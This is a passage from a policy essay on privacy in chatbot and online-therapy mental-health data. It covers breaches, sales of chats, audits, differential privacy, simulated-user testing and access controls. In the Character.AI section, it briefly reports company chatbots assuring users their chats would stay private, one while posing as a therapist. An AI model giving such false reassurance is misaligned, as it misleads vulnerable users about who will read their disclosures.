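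### Theft: Vastaamo's therapy notes

The patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, included notes from therapy sessions. It was open to the internet from November 2017 to March 2019, according to *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence* (Hård af Segerstad, 2026). Finnish courts found that a hacker named Aleksanteri Kivimäki downloaded it in November 2018. In March 2019 an attacker deleted the database and left a ransom message. Vastaamo must have known by then that an outsider might have the data, but it didn't tell the regulator until September 2020, according to *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (EDPB, 2022).

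The patients therefore had no warning for a year and a half. In 2020 the hacker tried to extort money from the company and then from the patients, threatening to publish what they had told their therapists. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that more than 24,000 people received demands, and that many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. Prosecutors said about 20 patients paid, according to SecurityWeek. Paying can't have helped them much, because Kivimäki published information about some 33,000 people, roughly the whole database.

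Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that an appeal court raised Kivimäki's sentence to six years and eleven months in February 2026, one month short of the maximum. On 13 July the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, which made the conviction final. Kivimäki, who denies the hack, had been free since September 2025 because he had already served most of his time. Police are now looking for him, and his lawyer thinks he is abroad.

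The company and its chief executive faced lighter consequences. The regulator fined Vastaamo €608,000 in December 2021, ten months after it had gone bankrupt, and a bankrupt company's other debts are paid before such a fine. In 2023 a court convicted the former chief executive, Ville Tapio, because he hadn't had patients' data encrypted or pseudonymised (DataBreaches, 2023). An appeal court acquitted him in December 2025, reasoning that the GDPR mentions these measures only as examples and that a person can't commit a crime by breaking a duty the law doesn't clearly define. The acquittal was still open to appeal when Hård af Segerstad wrote about it. Legislators who want companies to store flags apart from names should therefore say so explicitly.

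In terms of contextual integrity, the theft changed the recipient of the notes from a therapist to a criminal, and then to anyone with an internet connection. Pseudonymisation would have kept the notes under code numbers and the names in a separate system. It works imperfectly for therapy notes, which often mention spouses and workplaces, but much better for flags. A thief who finds "S11" beside a random number cannot tell whom it describes unless he also gets into the system that holds the names. Safety summaries fall somewhere between the two because they are written in prose.

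Encryption protects files that a thief copies, but not if the thief logs in as an administrator. The appeal court found that Vastaamo had managed its administrators' credentials badly. Deletion is more dependable, and a chatbot company can delete a dismissed flag within months, while clinics usually have to keep patients' notes for years.

### Sharing with advertisers: BetterHelp and Cerebral

BetterHelp, an American online counselling company, asks new customers in a questionnaire whether they have had suicidal thoughts. During sign-up it promised several times to use their health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling. According to a complaint the FTC announced in 2023, the company gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It told Facebook which people had been in therapy before so that Facebook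 could show BetterHelp's advertisements to similar people. When journalists reported the sharing in 2020, BetterHelp denied it.

An email address from a counselling service reveals that its owner has looked for counselling. BetterHelp also ran a service for LGBTQ people called Pride Counseling, so an address from that list could also suggest that its owner is LGBTQ. BetterHelp passed the data to advertising companies without limiting what they could do with it, so Facebook and others were free to use it for their own research and to improve their advertising.

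The FTC's final order bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising. It also requires the company to tell the recipients to delete the data, to get explicit consent before certain other disclosures, and to limit how long it keeps data. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds. The FTC says the Facebook campaign brought in tens of thousands of paying customers, at $60 to $90 a week each. Even 20,000 customers at the lowest price would have paid BetterHelp $7.8 million in six and a half weeks. Much of that went to counsellors, but the payment alone still looks like a weak deterrent, and the ban matters more.

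Cerebral, a telehealth company, leaked data mainly through tracking tools, code that sends information about a site's visitors to other companies. According to the FTC's complaint, Cerebral promised "safe, secure, and discreet" care but gave LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others sensitive information about nearly 3.2 million people, including names, prescription histories and insurance details. Cerebral also sent more than 6,000 patients postcards, without envelopes, that seemed to reveal their diagnosis. For much of 2021, it failed to block former employees from opening patients' records.

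In 2024 Cerebral agreed to an order that permanently bans it from using health information for most advertising. It also agreed to refund nearly $5.1 million to customers it had misled about cancelling their subscriptions, not to the people whose data it had shared. The order set a civil penalty of $10 million and suspended $8 million of it because the company couldn't pay the full amount. The remaining $2 million is about 63 cents for each person whose data Cerebral shared.

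Tracking tools could reveal a chatbot company's flags without anyone deciding to share them. If a website opens a page with "crisis-support" in its address whenever software flags a chat, a tracking tool on that page would report the address to an advertising company, which could infer the flag. A contract with the advertising company would help only if someone had noticed the problem. It is safer to ban outside trackers from every page that a flag can open and to check regularly what those pages send.

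### "Anonymised" conversations: Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared data from those conversations with Loris.ai, a company that the charity's founder had started and the charity partly owned. Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the mood of a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The charity ended the agreement within days of the report.

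Crisis Text Line said in its defence that the data were anonymised and that Loris could see them only in a secure system the charity controlled. Silicon Republic pointed to earlier studies that had traced supposedly anonymous records back to individuals. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), boyd, a founding member of the charity's board, concedes that re-identification was possible, and explains that the charity had removed details and forbidden re-identification by contract. There seems to be no evidence that anybody identified a texter.

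EPIC (2022) objected that the arrangement made commercial use of people's most vulnerable moments, an objection that would hold even if the anonymisation had been perfect. It quoted the charity's 2016 promise: "no commercial use. Never ever ever." The charity had cited a letter in which EPIC called it a "model steward" of personal data. EPIC replied that it had written the letter after a conversation about academic research, and that the charity hadn't mentioned Loris.

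As boyd tells it, the charity first stored conversations so that people could continue them later. It then used them to train counsellors and to decide which new texters to answer first, and gave vetted researchers access to scrubbed data. The board refused to sell data outright, though many groups wanted to buy it. But it let Loris use scrubbed data, on terms similar to the researchers', to build training in the skills the charity's counsellors had learned. Some board members hoped that the charity's stake in Loris would one day pay for crisis work. boyd voted in favour because better training elsewhere might leave fewer people needing a crisis line, and now calls that vote a mistake.

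Each of these uses resembled the one before, but customer service software does very little for someone in crisis. Anonymisation changed the type of information, but the recipient was now a business and most texters had never read the terms. A chatbot company that uses flagged chats to improve its own suicide detection has a better case, because the people who benefit are at least in the same position as those who wrote the chats.

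The contract limits here may well have worked as intended, but the charity lacked a ban on commercial use that its board couldn't override by vote. It could have put such a ban in its agreement with texters and asked each of them before making an exception. Ending a data-sharing agreement stops new data from arriving, but it doesn't remove what the recipient's software has already learned.

### A bankrupt company's risk scores

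Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. An early version of the deal covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that this version also included users' locations and the company's internal risk scores. Forty-two attorneys general objected. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The buyer was formed one day before Character.AI selected its first bid, of $10 million.

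Character.AI says the sale now excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. If the court approves, the buyer will receive adults' chats. It is unclear whether the buyer will also get the adults' risk scores, or what those scores measure. They might concern fraud or rule-breaking rather than a user's state of mind. Still, no other known case has come as close to a sale of monitoring outputs.

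Character.AI's users had reason to expect that their chats would stay private. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that government lawyers found the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats. But when users asked its chatbot, it told them, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes another of the company's chatbots, which posed as a therapist and promised a tester that everything would stay "just between you and me". Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review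 any sale.

There is a reasonable case for transferring recent safety records when a platform is sold, because a user who was in crisis the day before the sale shouldn't lose whatever protection the old owner had set up. That justifies transferring current records for a few weeks, but not years of old scores. Leaving out the scores won't achieve much by itself, though, because a buyer with the chats can use its own software to produce new scores.

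The main problem is that the chats would go to a new owner, and a user who trusted Character.AI knows nothing about that owner. The court could require the company to ask each adult for permission and delete the chats of anyone who doesn't agree. Adults can already delete their accounts, but somebody who stopped using the service two years ago may not have heard about the sale. A buyer could probably accept this condition, given the price. Even if the whole $32 million were for the chats, the buyer would be paying about $1.70 for each adult American account.

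Some of the data may also be evidence in the lawsuits that parents have brought against Character.AI over their children's suicides. A court-appointed custodian could hold that evidence so that the families can still get it if the data is deleted or sold.

### Chats left open by mistake

In January 2026 an independent researcher found that Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users, had left their messages in an unsecured database that could be read without breaking in. *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that users had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly and had it write suicide notes. *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (Malwarebytes, 2026) explains that the app passes messages to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The app had also kept its own copy of the messages, which OpenAI's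 and Anthropic's security did not protect, though users may have assumed it did.

Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) and Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describe two similar leaks that researchers at the news site Cybernews found.

| Service | Reported | What was exposed | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps | October 2025 | Millions of conversations from over 400,000 users | A message delivery system with no protection |
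| Chat & Ask AI | January 2026 | 300 million messages from over 25 million users | An exposed database |
| 302.ai, an AI platform | October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | A cloud storage folder |

Cybernews found no confirmed malicious access to 302.ai's files, but a company that leaves a folder open may not have kept good records of who accessed it.

These reports describe chats, not flags or reviewers' notes. That distinction matters less now that anyone who copies an exposed database can use a language model to label every message and find the suicidal users without the company's flags. The thief's labels would contain false alarms too, but these would matter little to a blackmailer. Keeping flags in a separate, encrypted store is still worthwhile if the company protects the chats just as well.

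The failures were basic, so the remedies are too. A company should require a login for every database and have someone outside the team look for open ones. It should also delete old chats, because a leak can expose only what the company still has. Other problems are on the user's phone. Oversecured's *Security Researchers Find Vulnerabilities in Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports flaws in several popular apps that could expose therapy conversations. Oversecured sells app security, so it has an interest in finding flaws, and a flaw doesn't mean that any conversations have leaked.

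Other chats became public because users misunderstood sharing features. In the summer of 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some about mental health. The users had created links to share their chats and ticked a box that let search engines find them. OpenAI soon removed the option. Weeks later, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose users had only pressed "share".

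People who sent a chat to one friend had chosen one recipient, but search engines let anyone find it. Encryption wouldn't have prevented this, since the pages were public by design. Companies should keep shared chats out of search engines by default and let the links expire. If a user tries to share a chat that software has flagged as a possible crisis, the chatbot could also protect them by asking whether they want anyone with the link to be able to read it.

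### Advertising inside chatbots

BetterHelp broke a promise, but a company that tells users plainly how it chooses advertisements may be acting legally. That leaves the question of whether it should use sensitive chats for this at all. The large companies say they don't. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, but said advertisers wouldn't see conversations and advertisements wouldn't appear near subjects such as mental health. Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to choose advertisements in many countries since December 2025, but says it leaves out topics such as health. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising.

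Software has to recognise that a conversation is about despair before it can keep advertisements out of it. The exclusion therefore creates another record of the user's state of mind and sends it to the advertising system, which especially should not have it. The company can reduce this risk by sending only the instruction "no advertisement", without a reason, and by using the same instruction for politics, children's accounts and a random share of ordinary chats. The advertising system should not store the instruction.

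Excluding conversations by topic will also miss some of what a distressed user reveals. Someone who asks at 4 a.m. about sleeping tablets, then cheap flats for one, then how to sell a wedding ring has not mentioned mental health. An advertising system could still learn that people who ask such questions click on ads for alcohol or loans. To prevent this, a company has to stop using any of the conversation for advertising for a while after a crisis flag, and perhaps any data from the account.

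### Insurers and employers

boyd writes that insurers wanted Crisis Text Line's data, and it is easy to see why. American health insurers generally can't charge an individual more because of past depression, but life and disability insurers often can. A life insurer could add chatbot records to the form on which applicants already authorise it to see their medical records. It could also look for them after a death, because in the first two years of a policy an American insurer can usually refuse to pay if the applicant concealed something important. If the novelist whose fictional suicide note set off a flag died in that period, the insurer might use the flag to argue that she had hidden suicidal thoughts.

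There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an insurer using a chatbot flag. Insurers would probably argue that people who know they are at high risk buy more cover, which raises the price for everyone else. Unreviewed flags are a bad solution because only about 12% of them were right in the earlier worked example, so insurers would mostly be charging the wrong people more.

Consent is weak protection here, because an applicant who needs insurance for a mortgage can't easily refuse to sign. That is a good reason for an outright ban. American law has banned health insurers and most employers from using genetic information since 2008, but the ban doesn't cover life insurance. Legislators could pass a similar ban for monitoring outputs that includes life insurance.

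Employers are more likely than insurers to hold such data already. Some business versions of chatbots let an employer export its staff's conversations, and the employer is technically able to run its own classifier over them, as schools do with pupils' writing. American disability law limits when an employer may ask staff about their mental health, but an employer that already has the chats might learn about it from them without asking.

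Workplace dashboards that show only totals can still reveal who was flagged. Suppose that in March a dashboard shows that software flagged three of the 20 people in a team. One person leaves, and in April the dashboard shows two of 19 for the same months. The manager now knows that the person who left was one of the three, and may be about to write them a reference.

A vendor can prevent this by showing totals only for large groups and not recalculating old figures when somebody leaves. Employers have a decent reason to want the totals, which might show that a night shift is wearing people out. An anonymous survey could also show this without anybody reading the staff's chats. Where an employer can read conversations, the chatbot should say so beside the text box, because a worker who has just had a terrible meeting may not remember whose account it is.

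## Auditing access without exposing users

Researchers and journalists discovered several of the leaks described above because anyone could open the databases. They can't discover in the same way that an employee has read an ex-girlfriend's chats, or that a reviewer has dismissed a real suicide plan. Outsiders need evidence from inside the company to check for these failures, and the best evidence is the conversations that users least want anyone to read.

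An audit also gives users' information to a new recipient. Auditors should therefore start with the least intrusive evidence that might answer their question, and ask for conversations only if that evidence isn't enough.

| Evidence | What it can answer | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Published counts | How often the company flags, reviews and refers | Very little, unless a count is small |
| Reports required by law | How companies compare, if they all count the same thing | As above |
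| Tests with simulated users | Whether the system catches a known crisis and ignores a known false alarm | Nothing about real users |
| Machine-made summaries of grouped chats | Which kinds of harmless chat the software flags | Details that slip into a summary |
| De-identified samples | How often flags and dismissals are wrong | The identity of anyone whose story gives them away |
| Named case files | Whether the company treated a particular person properly | Everything, to a few officials |

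### Counts and California's yearly reports

As with OpenAI's referrals to the police, a count means little without the number of cases it was drawn from. A company could publish the number of cases at each step, from flag to police outcome, without revealing anything about any individual user, as long as it doesn't break the totals down too finely.

From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) will require operators of companion chatbots to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online. Each operator must state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe its protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from engaging in suicidal talk. The reports can't include identifiers or personal information.

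The count of referrals will be hard to interpret. It covers notices rather than people, so a user who sees the helpline number 40 times adds 40 to the total. Software that often shows the helpline number to users who aren't in distress, such as novelists, will produce a high count. A low count could mean that few users were in distress or that the software missed them. The law limits the report to the listed items, so a company that wants to disclose its number of users has to publish it elsewhere.

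An earlier draft would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as of July 2025. Operators would also have needed regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary. TechNet and other trade groups objected that the reports and audits would cost general-purpose services a lot without reducing risk much.

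The final law includes neither the audits nor those two counts. It still requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts using evidence-based methods, but not to report the results. The trade groups' objection to audits had some merit because audits are expensive. Their objection to the count of detections is much weaker, since a company that has to show a helpline number must already detect the users who need it. Comparing detections with referrals would also have shown how often a company noticed a suicidal user without making a referral.

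### Three flagged users in one town

Local figures would help health services, but they can expose people. Suppose a company reports that its software flagged three users for suicidal thoughts in March in a town where 600 people use the chatbot. A stranger who picked one of the 600 at random would have a one in 200 chance of finding a flagged user.

Suppose the company adds that all three were under 18, and the town has 40 teenage users. Each teenager's chance of being one of the three rises to three in 40. A mother who received an alert about her son knows that he is one of them, so the other two must be among his 39 peers. If two of his friends missed school that month, she may think they are the other two, and the rumour would hurt them even if she is wrong.

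One remedy is a minimum group size, where the company could print "fewer than ten" for any smaller count, including zero. But if it also publishes a county total of 58 and figures of 41 and 14 for the only other two towns, anyone can subtract and work out that the hidden count is three. The company therefore has to withhold one of the other towns' figures too, or publish only the county total.

Another remedy is to add a small random number to each count before publication. Differential privacy, the theory behind this method, limits how much any one person's record can change the odds of any published result to a factor of e^ε, where the company chooses ε. If each person is counted at most once, the company can meet this limit by drawing random numbers with an average size of 1/ε from a sharply peaked curve called a Laplace distribution.

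With ε set at 0.5, the noise shifts each count by an average of two, up or down, and one person's record can change the probability of any given published count by a factor of at most about 1.65. The town's three might appear as one or five, so the mother can't rely on it. The county's 58 would typically be off by about 3%, and a national total would hardly change. But the company must draw the noise only once for each count. If it republished the same count with fresh noise every day, anyone could average 100 days of figures and typically miss the true count by only about 0.25.

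Both methods can hide failures as well as users' identities. If managers overruled reviewers three times in a year, added noise could change the published count to zero. A company should publish exact counts of such events as worldwide totals, with no breakdown by age or location, and give the regulator the details.

### Tests with simulated users

Auditors can test chatbots with simulated users, who have no privacy to lose. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which one AI model played a vulnerable user and another judged the chatbot's replies. The simulated users had depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, and each wanted one of six things, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran all 30 combinations three times on each of nine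 chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

To check the method, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges. They considered 80% of the exchanges at least broadly plausible and only 1% clearly artificial. Their ratings of how concerning the replies were correlated at 0.49 with the AI judge's and at 0.41 with each other's. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, though neither correlation is high.

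Replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and they grew more concerning as conversations went on. The chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores may not apply to current models. The main limitation here is that the audit didn't test whether a company's software would have flagged these users or whether a reviewer would have helped them.

Auditors could adapt the method to test monitoring. They might write 500 conversations in which the user is in danger and 500 that only look dangerous, such as some about tinnitus and some by novelists, and run them through the live service in several languages. This would measure sensitivity directly, which is very hard to do with real chats because so few users are in danger. Auditors would have to calculate the share of flags that are correct from the test results and an estimate of the real base rate, because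 half of the simulated users are in danger, far more than among real users.

A few people at the company would need to know about the test so that they could stop a call to the police, but the reviewers shouldn't know. At five minutes a case, 500 simulated crises would take the reviewers about 42 hours, so auditors should spread the test over several weeks to avoid delaying help for real users.

The company should also have to show the auditors its logs afterwards. OpenAI and the Youth AI Safety Institute still disagree about why no alerts came from the institute's new accounts. The logs could show whether the links were active, whether software flagged the chats and whether a reviewer dismissed them.

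The same method can catch snooping. An auditor could create an account in the name of an invented celebrity, never trigger a flag, and see whether an employee opens it. But simulations can only test for problems that someone anticipated, and few auditors would have come up with the Ash user's code of shapes and colours.

### Machine-made summaries

Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in December 2024, looks for patterns in real conversations without showing them to an analyst (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model extracts features such as the topic and language of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each group, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups that involve too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify a person.

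The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has also used Clio to find errors in its safety software, such as wrongly flagged conversations about combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons. An analyst can learn from a group of such conversations that the threshold for flagging violence needs adjusting, without reading any of them.

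The minimum group size protects unusual users but also hides them from the analyst. If the software keeps missing one person's coded messages, the analyst won't see the failure, because one person is too few to form a group. A group's description can also reveal something about its members if they all work for the same employer or belong to the same small community.

Anthropic runs Clio itself, so outsiders have to trust its choice of questions and its account of the answers. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the questions, setting the minimum group size and adding invented conversations to check that they appear in the expected results. The regulator should also ask who can turn the protections off, because Anthropic runs a version for safety investigations that keeps the link to users' accounts, with access limited to authorised staff.

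### De-identified samples in a secure setting

Auditors have to read some real chats to check whether the software and the reviewers judged them correctly. Removing the names is not enough to protect users' identities. In 2006 AOL released search queries from about 650,000 users, with code numbers in place of names. New York Times reporters soon traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia who had searched for local services and for people with her surname. A long conversation with a chatbot usually contains far more clues to a user's identity than those searches did.

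Auditors should read samples on a system they can't copy from, and take away only results that someone else has checked. OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on patients' records, goes further. Researchers write their analysis on dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and they receive only summary tables. A public log lists every analysis. A chatbot auditor could submit its own classifier in the same way, find out how often it disagreed with the company's, and then read only some of the chats where the two disagreed.

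Auditors need to read only a fairly small number of chats. If they read 300 randomly chosen dismissals and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all dismissals were wrong. In the earlier worked example, reviewers wrongly dismissed 135 of about 9,600 flagged users, or 1.4%, so a sample of 300 would contain about four of these mistakes. The sample needn't grow with the service, but it would have to be larger to compare languages. Random reading remains a poor way to find crises that the software never flagged.

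### British Columbia's order

A sample of cases can show how often a company makes mistakes, but a bereaved family wants to know what happened in one case. Only someone with access to the file of the person who died can check what the software flagged, who read it and why they decided as they did.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been trying to get this kind of information since February 2026. After media reports linked ChatGPT to the Tumbler Ridge killings, the commissioner's office asked OpenAI for its "policies, practices, and the specific interactions that its applications had" with the shooter. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI didn't comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether an official acted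 lawfully.

The investigation mainly concerns how ChatGPT handled personal information in its replies, including whether those replies could influence behaviour. It may not settle whether OpenAI's staff were right not to tell the police about the account.

The Canadian Press does not report the legal grounds for OpenAI's challenge, and the company did not immediately respond to the news agency's request for comment. An argument that a province can't regulate a Californian company would face a precedent from 18 February 2026, when British Columbia's highest court upheld the commissioner's decision against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company (Mondaq, *Court of Appeal upholds broad reach of provincial privacy laws*). The commissioner's office (OIPC) announced OpenAI's challenge on 27 October, and its *Newsroom* page showed no outcome by 25 November.

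Like the commissioner, the provincial government has been unable to get records from OpenAI. The attorney general said the company wouldn't give the province the shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A judge in California has now ordered their release, so the public may read most of them before the privacy commissioner receives the documents it ordered OpenAI to produce.

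A company should be able to challenge an order that asks for more than the regulator needs, but the challenge shouldn't leave the regulator with nothing for months. The law could require the company to deposit the records with the court immediately and let the regulator inspect the undisputed part while a judge considers the rest. Otherwise regulators have to rely largely on what a company chooses to tell them, as they partly did in the earlier Canadian investigation of ChatGPT's training data.

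Regulators' access should be limited too. An inspector can read a file at the company's office and take notes without names, so that the regulator doesn't build its own collection of crisis chats. If the user is alive and not under investigation, the inspector should normally ask their permission first. The law should also exempt any copies from public records requests, because one such request exposed pupils' writing in Vancouver, Washington.

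### Logs and approvals

Inspectors can check very little if the company didn't record its decisions at the time. The most basic record is a log of who opened which chat, when and why. "Safety" is useless as a reason because it could justify opening any chat, so the system should require the number of an open case and block access if there isn't one.

Without such a block, staff may snoop, as some have done with health records. After a driver killed 11 people at Vancouver's Lapu Lapu Day festival in 2025, 36 healthcare workers snooped on records in 71 incidents, the OIPC announced in February 2026. News events seem to prompt this curiosity, so a chatbot company should check its access log most closely after a shooting or a celebrity's death. Software can also flag employees who repeatedly open the same account or share a surname with its user. The team that reads the chats shouldn't be able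 to edit the log, and someone outside the company should receive a copy of each entry as it is made.

Before the company discloses anything to outsiders, a second person should read the original messages and agree to the disclosure. Someone who reads only the first reviewer's summary will repeat any mistake in it.

This rule prevents unjustified disclosures but also blocks some justified ones. Suppose the reviewers decide independently, and each approves 90% of justified disclosures and 10% of unjustified ones.

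| Who has to approve | Justified disclosures that go ahead | Unjustified disclosures that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, who must agree | 81% | 1% |
| Two reviewers, with a third if they disagree | 97% | 3% |

The third option is clearly the best for most cases. Real reviewers have the same training and find the same messages confusing, so the true improvement would be smaller. If a user has taken an overdose and stopped replying, one reviewer should be able to call an ambulance and get the second opinion afterwards.

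### Notice, correction and deletion

Telling users afterwards that someone read their chat helps protect them and gives the company a check that logs can't provide. A log entry might show that a reviewer opened an account on Tuesday because of a suicide flag. The company may learn only from the user that they wrote nothing alarming that week and that the reviewer is their former husband. If the police ask the company to delay the notice, the delay should have an end date, and someone other than the police should approve any extension.

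A user who disputes a flag should get a decision from a reviewer who didn't handle the original case. If the reviewer accepts that a flagged "plan" was, for example, a chapter of a novel, the company should correct its record and tell everyone who received the flag. European law already requires a company that corrects personal data to inform each recipient, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A police force may still keep its copy, but the copy would carry the correction.

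When the user and reviewer still disagree, the company can keep the reviewer's judgement and attach the user's explanation, so that later readers see both.

Every flag and note should get a deletion date when the company creates it. OpenAI has adopted formal schedules for keeping and deleting personal data, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*. *Canadian Privacy Regulators' Joint Investigation into ChatGPT Released* (Di Felice, 2026) notes that OpenAI will send the commissioners quarterly reports on its commitments. A regulator can test a schedule by creating a simulated user, triggering a flag and asking the company to find it the day after its deletion date. Access logs have to be kept longer than the chats, or an employee could snoop on a record shortly before its deletion and leave no evidence. The logs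 should identify the user's account only by a code.

### An independent body that sees refusals

Suppose a company's reviewers send 1,000 worrying cases to its managers in a year, and the managers refer 200 to the police. An independent body that saw only the referrals could find people whom the company reported unfairly, but it would not learn about a dangerous user among the other 800, so it would miss a case like the Tumbler Ridge account.

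The body should therefore see every case in which a manager overruled a reviewer or the staff disagreed, and a random sample of the rest. Under this rule, the Tumbler Ridge account would have gone to review in the summer of 2025, because about a dozen employees argued about it. If the body's reviewers think a user is still dangerous, they should send the case back to the company the same day. If the company still refuses to contact the police, the reviewers should be able to do so themselves.

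Hindsight is a serious problem for this kind of review because once people know that a user killed someone, almost any violent message looks like a warning. Reviewers should first judge each case without knowing the outcome, and cases that ended badly should be mixed with many that didn't. Otherwise the body will push the company to refer everyone who resembles the last attacker.

The company shouldn't appoint the body's members or control their budget, so a levy on all large providers would be a better way to fund it than a contract with each one. The body would expose users' chats to more strangers, but a dozen people reading several hundred cases a year would add little to the thousands of reviewers a large service may already need. They might also be the only readers with no stake in the company's reputation.

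The body or a regulator could publish a short list of figures each year:

- the share of simulated crises that produced no flag, by language
- the longest waits for a human to read an urgent flag
- the number of times managers overruled reviewers, with refusals and referrals counted separately
- the share of referrals in which the police found no danger, and the share in which nobody found out
- the number of chats that staff opened without an open case
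- the share of users who received a notice after someone read their chat, and the share of appeals that succeeded
- the number of expired records that a test could still retrieve

A company can make some of these figures look better without improving anything. For example, it would get fewer appeals if it told fewer users that someone had read their chats, so the number of notices has to appear beside the number of appeals. A sudden fall in unexplained access could mean that staff have stopped snooping or that they have learned to enter someone else's case number. Checking who opens the invented celebrity's account would help show which explanation is right.
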